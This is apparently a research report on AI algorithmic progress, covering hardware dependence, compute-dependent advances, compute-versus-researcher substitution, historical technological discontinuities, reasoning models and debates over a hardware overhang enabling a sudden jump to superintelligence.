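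Capsule networks are one of the few unsuccessful cases Hooker discusses. These image classifiers, from 2017, were meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for matrix multiplication. They might have succeeded on other hardware, or they might not have been good enough. Hooker admits that this is hard to know for any idea. Without a test on different hardware, almost any failure can be blamed on the chips.

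Her account of LISP and Prolog is some evidence against the strongest version of her argument. Rule-based AI had suitable languages, specialised machines and decades of attention. That support may have kept it popular for longer, but it still lost its lead to neural networks.

Selection also affects explanations based on data. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* finds that well-known AI breakthroughs came an average of about 18 years after the key algorithm but less than three years after the key dataset. For example, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program used a variant of an algorithm published 23 years earlier and a collection of games released only two years earlier. The essay suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor. But if a breakthrough needs several ingredients, the one that arrives last will always have the shortest delay. A short delay after graphics processors arrived likewise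 doesn't prove that they were the only thing missing.

### The delay after suitable hardware

| Method | Idea | Suitable hardware | Leading result | Years after idea | Years after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep networks for digits | 1988 or earlier | 2007 (CUDA) | 2010 | 22 or more | 3 |
| Convolutional networks for object photographs | 1989 | 2007 (CUDA) | 2011 | 22 | 4 |
| Convolutional networks for ImageNet | 1989 | 2007 (CUDA) | 2012 (AlexNet) | 23 | 5 |
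| Transformer | 2017 | Already available | 2017 | Under 1 | None |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | By 2017 | By 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | Up to 33 | Up to 7 |

The last column depends on what counts as suitable hardware. For AlexNet, the delay is about seven years counting from the first neural networks on graphics processors, five counting from CUDA, and less than two counting from January 2011, when Cireşan's group was already using the same card. The mixture-of-experts figures are upper limits because they are based on DeepSeek-V3, a prominent example that may not have been the first leading model of its kind. Reinforcement learning for reasoning isn't in the table because nobody knows how large a model it needs, so the date when suitable hardware became available is also unknown.

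A reasonable central estimate is that the ideas that eventually succeeded did so three to five years after usable hardware became available, about the same delay as for number formats. This estimate is based on very few cases, three of which involve the same change in hardware. Measured from when the idea was first proposed, the delay ranges from less than a year to about three decades, so an idea's age is a poor guide to how soon it will succeed. A new method can also spread almost at once if it suits chips that researchers already own, as the Transformer did.

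## Does finding better algorithms require more compute?

A method can depend on compute in two ways. It may need a large training run to be useful, or researchers may need large experiments to discover that it works. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run, but this does not by itself show that finding such a method takes large training runs.

The Transformer helps most in large training runs, but its inventors demonstrated it with small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the two translation models in the original paper at 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at a third of its maximum speed could repeat the larger run in less than a day.

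The amount of compute needed to discover better algorithms matters most if compute stops growing. Researchers could still discover methods like the Transformer with small experiments. If discovery required experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, a company could run only a few, and adding researchers would not help much.

### How small experiments mislead

Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". He gave no count, but few people have seen as many ideas tested at large scale.

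A made-up example shows how this can happen. Method A saves compute in small runs, but its gain shrinks by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. Method B starts out worse than the existing method, but its gain grows by 50% with each tenfold increase.

| Training compute | Gain from method A | Gain from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.3× | 0.8× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 0.95× | 2.7× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69× | 9.1× |

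Anyone who tested only at 10^18 FLOP would choose A and then waste compute in a large run. Strict data filtering may behave like A, since it helps small networks most.

Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on how his company deals with this. Researchers try many ideas at small scale, retest the ones that work at medium scale, and take the survivors into larger experiments. This procedure would reject A at a later stage, after spending some compute on it, and would discard B at the first stage.

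### Seven advances, sorted by scale

Sanderson and colleagues tried to find out which advances in language models resemble B. They compared each advance with its predecessor at two levels of compute. They called it compute-independent if the gains were similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helped little or not at all at the lower level but a lot at the higher one. "Compute-dependent" is close to what this report has called "scale-dependent".

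They estimated gains from published results, then tested five of the seven advances on small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the new method took to reach the same loss. (When a method never got there, they used its own best loss as the target.)

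| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
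| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention lets each token use only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, which made one model generate 12 times as fast but didn't improve training. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing FLOP.

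The published gains are rough estimates. The 11× gain credited to mixture of experts is the whole difference in training time between DeepSeek-V3 and a Meta model, but the two models also differed in many other ways. The 4.8× gain for sparse attention is a twofold saving in parameters multiplied by a 2.4-fold saving in time per step. This probably counts part of the saving twice, because smaller networks take less time per step anyway.

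The experiments are weak evidence for the two classes. They leave out the Transformer and mixture of experts, which have the largest gains. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention and multi-query attention ended with losses of 3.418 and 3.535, both better than the baseline's 3.542, so their gains should be above 1, but they are reported as below 1. The combined gain from the "independent" advances also fell by almost half when the network roughly doubled in size, which hardly supports calling them independent, though the drop may partly be because the larger network stopped at an earlier stage of its training.

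Josephson, who co-wrote this work, draws a stronger conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He argues that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. The published estimates in the table give a share of 86 to 89% on a logarithmic scale, close to the MIT team's figure for the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

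Either percentage describes where the gains appeared, not what researchers needed to find them. The MIT team measured a sixfold advantage for the Transformer at only 10^15 FLOP, so a tiny experiment would have revealed it. The memory saved by multi-query attention follows from its design, and an engineer can calculate it for a model of any size without training one. Speech recognition supports Josephson's view better. Sanderson and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scale in speech recognition, so a single small test would have favoured the wrong design.

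Compute can also help with discoveries that need only small experiments. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a company with many chips can run more of these experiments at once and automate more of the search. It may therefore find more compute-independent advances than a smaller rival, even though the rival has enough chips to test any one of them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and restricted chips

Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to examine what a developer can achieve without the best chips. Training it took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, the export version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better, took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek needed fewer hours because it used a form of attention that needs less memory, a mixture-of-experts architecture, and its own method for training with 8-bit numbers (FP8).

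Export controls did not stop a skilled team from nearly matching the leaders. The result is impressive even though part of the 11-fold gap may come from the comparison with Meta's model, which Rohin Shah considered unusually inefficient.

DeepSeek had a lot of compute, so its case is weaker evidence about research done with little. By the usual rule, the final run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over 100,000 times as much as the larger original Transformer. Josephson himself notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale. The company's chief executive has said that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

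DeepSeek could also learn from companies with more compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists several ways a follower can do this: training on a leading model's text, studying how that model behaves, reading papers, hearing rumours, and knowing that something is possible. Each of these reduces the number of experiments the follower has to run. Published work on mixture of experts, for example, went back decades.

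Nobody outside the company knows how many experiments DeepSeek avoided this way, or how much compute it spent on its own. A record of which ideas it tested, and at what scale, would help. But DeepSeek was following rivals that kept buying chips, so even that record wouldn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing everywhere. No developer could then learn from others' ever larger experiments, and the whole field might slow down more than DeepSeek did.

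### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as an economic question. Research requires both compute and labor. When compute is short, adding researchers might make up for it if they choose better experiments and design them more carefully, or they might all have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

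The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures which is closer to the truth. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies will use σ% more compute per researcher. A common formula for the combined research effort F is

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, and the two values of one half give them equal weight. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and a company hires more researchers without buying more chips.

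| σ | Effort with 10× the researchers | Effort with 100× the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |

When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers helps only up to a limit. At 0.5, for example, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the research effort if compute stayed fixed. σ therefore matters a great deal for predictions that AI systems will take over the research.

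Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips and got a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

Then they tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can afford:

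E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x accounts for smaller experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

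The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, so by this measure they were substituting it for other inputs. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, so they probably can't do without them.

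The data don't show which reading is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. It also makes their figure for compute per employee a third of training compute divided by headcount, so once the second regression controls for training compute, prices can explain only differences in headcount. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong", and it deserves little weight.

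The first estimate isn't robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and it was 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements.

Better records could answer much of this question, especially records of each company's research compute by year, the size of its experiments and the number of its researchers (the headcounts Whitfill and Wu used include other staff). Companies should have enlarged their experiments in step with their training runs if near-frontier experiments are essential, but could have kept them the same size and run more if small ones are enough. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials, which could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve.

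Newer economic models still leave the question open. Tadepalli leaves compute for experiments out of his model but says that a lack of it could hold back progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a shortage of compute for experiments from possible shortages of compute to train models and to run AI researchers.

### Where research compute goes

Denain and Wu have since compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending before going public.

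| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which are experimental runs that prepare for the final one.

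These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail or wait for one another. Denain and Wu also had to estimate the cost of the final runs from training compute, chip prices and how busy the chips were.

For OpenAI, everything else cost about nine times as much as the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that research took a third as much compute as training. The figures probably differ because "training" in the news report included many experimental runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias their first estimate if the ratio had stayed the same for a decade, but nobody knows whether it did.

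The figures also put DeepSeek-V3 in perspective. If DeepSeek divided its chip time the way these three companies divided their money, its research and training together would have taken roughly 12 to 29 million H800 hours instead of 2.8 million. (Meta's experiments would likewise come on top of its 30.84 million.)

If followers can run fewer experiments by learning from the leaders, a larger share of their spending should go to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Even MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models. Without that estimate, the share falls to about 12%.

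The split shows that companies consider experiments worth a lot of money, but it doesn't show how large each experiment has to be. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs could have paid for nine more sets of final runs, or for 9,000 experiments that each cost a thousandth as much as a set.

### If compute stops growing

Forethought has worked out what scale-dependent algorithms imply for research on a fixed amount of compute. It uses the first version of the MIT results, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would have raised efficiency only 155-fold. Counting from 2017, Forethought calculates that efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Counting from 2012, as the MIT team does for its yearly rates, the doubling times would be about 21 and 11 months. Either way, progress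 would have been about half as fast, and nearly all of the remaining gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

The evidence most obviously suggests that progress would slow if compute stopped growing, but Forethought thinks it could also support the opposite view. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, as GPT-4's size may have done for reasoning training, then the methods available at 10^18 FLOP are a poor guide to how many are available at 10^27 or 10^32. A halt at a very high level might therefore leave researchers with a large stock of unexplored methods.

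Better prediction from small experiments could also loosen the limit. Researchers could find method B without a large run by testing it at several small sizes. Its gain would be about 0.36× at 10^16 FLOP, 0.53× at 10^17 and 0.8× at 10^18, a trend that passes 1× before 10^19. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, better prediction raises x, so the same compute supports more useful experiments. But a single rise in x would only raise the ceiling, and x would have to keep rising to keep a growing number of researchers productive.

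According to Josephson, the researcher Tom Davidson makes a similar argument and adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though there are fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than a few years ago. Experiments of that size may be large enough to show which methods improve with scale, so steady progress doesn't prove that tiny experiments would be enough.

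## Has a better algorithm ever caused a sudden jump in capability?

Yearly rates of algorithmic progress are averages, so an occasional huge jump among many small improvements might not show up in them. The best candidates for such a jump in machine learning are AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models. All three raised some scores abruptly, but they look more like the start of faster progress, and none clearly put the field ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

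### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last record)

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear and the new record plainly departed from it.

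When progress is exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms. If efficiency usually improves by a factor of r each year, a single improvement by a factor of g equals ln g ÷ ln r years of progress at that rate.

| Single gain | Years of progress at 1.6× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100× | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1,000× | 14.7 | 6.3 | 3 |

The three rates are roughly those of the nanoGPT speedrun, the older estimates for language models, and Anson Ho's recent guess. The number of years measures how far an advance departs from the trend, rather than how much it matters. At 10× a year, a 1,000-fold gain would equal three years of progress, which is too few for a moderate discontinuity, though it would transform what a laboratory could do with its chips.

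The size of a jump also depends on what one measures. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so there was no jump for those. Nuclear weapons were likewise a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy.

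The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter just as much. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

### Ten large jumps in history

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions from readers, friends and their own searches, including image searches for abrupt graphs. They then chose measures they could find data for, which gave them 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust.

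These shares are far too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats the shares as a loose upper limit.

Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses what may have caused each one.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
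| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Replaced the first cable, which soon failed |
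| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten Paris, at the expense of accuracy |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design, very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy, enormous spending |
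| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile must fly very fast to go that far |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | New class of materials |

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If the plane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they had become much faster. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped when planes first made the crossing, even though their speed had been increasing gradually for years.

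Sharp changes in the rate of progress often accompany jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the first large advance is a reason to expect more soon.

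Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. Those trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all the others. A score on one benchmark is more like a single feature than like overall usefulness, so one would expect benchmark scores to jump more often than general ability.

### AlexNet

The study included two trends from AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the best entry in the annual ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut this to 16.4% in 2012. The rate had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, so AlexNet's 9.4-point drop was equal to almost four years of progress at that rate.

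AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's improvement as a jump of three years' progress at the previous rate. The jump is four years if measured using the logarithm of the error rate, and six using its reciprocal. The last two figures are probably fairer, since cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. But the ImageNet contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so all three figures depend on a trend with just two points.

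Progress also sped up after AlexNet. In experiments by Hernandez and Brown, error fell from 20.9% with AlexNet to 7.1% with ResNet-50, from 2015, a drop of about 30% a year. Between 2010 and 2011, the winning entry's error had fallen by about 9%. These figures come from different set-ups, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the acceleration was real. Better algorithms explain only part of it, because AlexNet's success also led researchers to train much larger networks on graphics processors.

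### The Transformer

Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer gave a 9.6× gain for a large training run, or about two years of progress. Higher published estimates, of 20 to 50×, would equal about three to four years of progress at 3× a year.

The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and developers had not yet trained very large Transformers in 2017, so these figures don't describe its effect that year. The MIT team's latest estimate is that it had contributed a 352× gain by 2023. That is more than five years of progress at 3× a year, or about 12 years at 1.6×, which would count as a moderate discontinuity if the gain had come all at once. But most of it came gradually over six years as training runs grew.

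The comparison is also partly circular. Estimates of the usual rate of progress cover periods that include the Transformer, so they already include part of its gain. A fair test would need a reliable rate for the years before 2017, and there is too little data to estimate one.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did far better on mathematics and science tests than GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

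They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the ratio was about 9×. They repeated this for MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, and for a mock version of the AIME. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

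The 10× gain from reasoning training equals about two years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. But laboratories also improve their models by using more compute. On the Rosetta Stone scale of ability, the best model improves by about 0.55 units a year, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units. By that measure, reasoning training put the field only about eight and a half months ahead.

Some of the gain also came from longer reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied this by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to the training and half to the extra reasoning. That split assumes Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the older model with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

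The gain varied by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and there was little on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, in which a model guesses the location of a photograph. Mathematics answers are easy to check, which makes them easy to train on. Reasoning models rose well above the trend of other models on the mock AIME, so there is a good case for a jump there, but the case for a jump in general ability is much weaker.

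Gains of this size were not new either. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. It converted each improvement into the increase in training compute that would give the same gain, which was usually 5 to 30× on the tasks the improvement suited.

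Such gains can't simply be multiplied to estimate overall progress, because most of these techniques help with a narrow range of tasks and several may correct the same weakness. Five gains of 10× that multiplied and applied to every task would produce a 100,000× improvement, far more than any credible estimate of overall progress in a single year. Reasoning training, by contrast, helped on most benchmarks, which makes it more important than many earlier improvements with a similar gain on their best test.

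### Faster progress since 2024

A large general jump caused by reasoning models should appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a change of slope instead. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizons show a similar pattern, with growth becoming 40% faster in October 2024.

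Epoch AI's figures for individual models support this reading. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, so at 8 points a year the best model would have reached about 139.8 by December 2024. o1 scored 142.3 that month, only about four months ahead of that trend. The lead would be larger if GPT-4 was above the trend. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 167. The 41-point rise since GPT-4 took three and a half years, compared with about five at the old rate.

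The faster rate has lasted. Epoch AI's September 2026 data show scores rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A one-time gain from a new method would have raised scores without changing how fast they rose afterward, so something must have kept pushing them up. Reinforcement learning could have done this if laboratories kept finding better ways to use it and devoted more compute to it.

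However, the evidence doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the change. Epoch AI's turning point comes about five months before OpenAI introduced o1, though neither estimate of when the change happened is exact. Laboratories were also buying better data and more chips over the same period. Epoch AI warns that index values from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier slope is less certain.

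### A jump in a score: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments that a model has to work out for itself. People can solve all of them, but leading models did poorly when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports a best score of 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

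Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and it is hard to tell from a score near zero how close a model is to succeeding. An increase from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months may therefore not reflect a jump in ability. Taking ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, can undo the curve.

| Date | Best score | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
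| 24 July 2026 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |

On this scale, the rise was fast but fairly steady, at about 1.1 a month up to July and 1.0 a month after that. (Counting from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the first figure would be about 0.8.) Three points from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a score can rise sharply without a sudden change in the pace of improvement.

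GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the task to a model and manages what it can remember. That harness treats every company's models alike. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points are evidence that better surrounding software can matter a great deal, not that the network was better trained. Davidson and colleagues had found the same effect of software in earlier models.

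A chart that went from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September would therefore combine a gain over time with a change of harness. Epoch AI's broader index shows no similar jump. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the rate since 2024.

### The hardware-overhang argument

These cases don't rule out a much larger jump in future. The main argument for one relies on a hardware overhang, a stock of installed compute that a new method could use at once to far greater effect than existing methods do. It has three steps:

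1. Companies already own a huge number of chips, which they bought for today's methods.
2. Someone discovers a method that achieves far more with each operation.
3. Nothing delays the use of that method on the existing chips.

Suppose a company can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a new method is 1,000 times as efficient as the old one. The company's effective compute would rise to 10^29 FLOP as soon as it could run the new method at full scale, without waiting for new chips or data centres.

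The argument depends mostly on its second step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the related claim that being able to copy a new AI system onto many computers would cause a jump. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Any program is easy to copy, yet new programs rarely cause jumps, because each copy replaces a program that was only slightly worse. A large stock of chips can make an existing jump bigger but can hardly start one.

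### Byrnes's case for a different kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes believes the second step will happen. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that language models will never do things like founding a company and building it into a billion-dollar business without human help. Since people can do this, some learning algorithm must be capable of it. Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs one, though nobody yet knows how it works. He thinks the algorithm is fairly simple, because its design has to fit in a small genome and the same design lets people learn farming, physics and industrial design.

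He expects that an AI based on such an algorithm could learn from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics processor. That would take a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The world's existing chips might be enough to run hundreds of millions of such systems.

Byrnes also guesses that once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence (ability far beyond any person's in nearly every field) will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. If the work divided perfectly, 300 researchers could do 30 person-years in about five weeks. His scenario doesn't depend on AI systems speeding up their own development.

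Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist without anybody having found it yet, despite how much money is at stake. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that nobody put wheels on suitcases until long after it was possible, and that mathematicians can take decades to find a short proof.

He also finds support for his view in past progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. Apart from the Transformer and its correct scaling, he credits the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. If a new approach also got close to its limit quickly, it would spend little time being only moderately useful. He doesn't consider this history strong evidence, but he thinks the case for a sudden jump is stronger for a brain-like algorithm,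 because it would not rely on training data for its abilities and would need so little compute that researchers could run experiments much faster.

### Early versions and gradual tuning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out the main objections in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a weaker version of any new method will come first. It might need 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime, and improving it would take time. Developers would run it on large clusters well before it worked on a gaming processor, and they might combine it with language models. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a processor, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

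A simple core idea can also be slow to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet building them took years of research. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that even AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, took 30 to 300 times as much compute to get far beyond the best human player as to reach the level of a skilled amateur.

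Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm must have worked. Someone else replied that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last piece. Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly. He claims that they will do nothing that language models can't already do until researchers have almost finished, so nobody will pay them much attention.

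Rivals test ideas at small scale, which should also make a jump less likely. If a method works on a few chips, several groups may notice it and improve it before anyone runs it on a whole data centre. But small tests can miss a method whose advantage appears only at large scale, so the result could surprise the first company to try it there. Byrnes's proposed algorithm would show up in small tests because it needs so little compute. He expects it to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their work, and thinks tens of thousands of groups would then be able to use it. Early testing would make it less likely that one company gets far ahead, but would not necessarily slow the technology's arrival.

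### Which premises past cases can test

Nobody disputes the first step of the overhang argument, that developers could use the data centres built for language models to scale up a new method quickly. Greenblatt himself notes this.

Past gains do provide evidence about the second step. The largest single gains that researchers have measured for language models were around 10× to 50× when developers adopted them, and the bigger estimates depend on years of scaling. Gains on single tasks have been larger. For example, Hernandez and Brown suspected a difference of 1,000-fold or more between DQN and AlphaGo at Go. This evidence doesn't rule out the 1,000-fold gain across most tasks that Byrnes's scenario needs, but such a gain has no known precedent in machine learning.

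For the third step, the evidence is more favourable to a jump. The Transformer suited existing chips and spread quickly, whereas new number formats, which needed new chips and training recipes, took years. Epoch AI also notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months. But a brain-like algorithm could run badly, as capsule networks do, on chips designed for multiplying large matrices.

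The evidence is mixed on how long tuning takes. Byrnes's estimate of a less than tenfold improvement since 2018 suggests that researchers soon run out of large gains. But contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun achieved about a 30-fold improvement through dozens of small changes, which suggests that a new method could keep improving for years after its first success.

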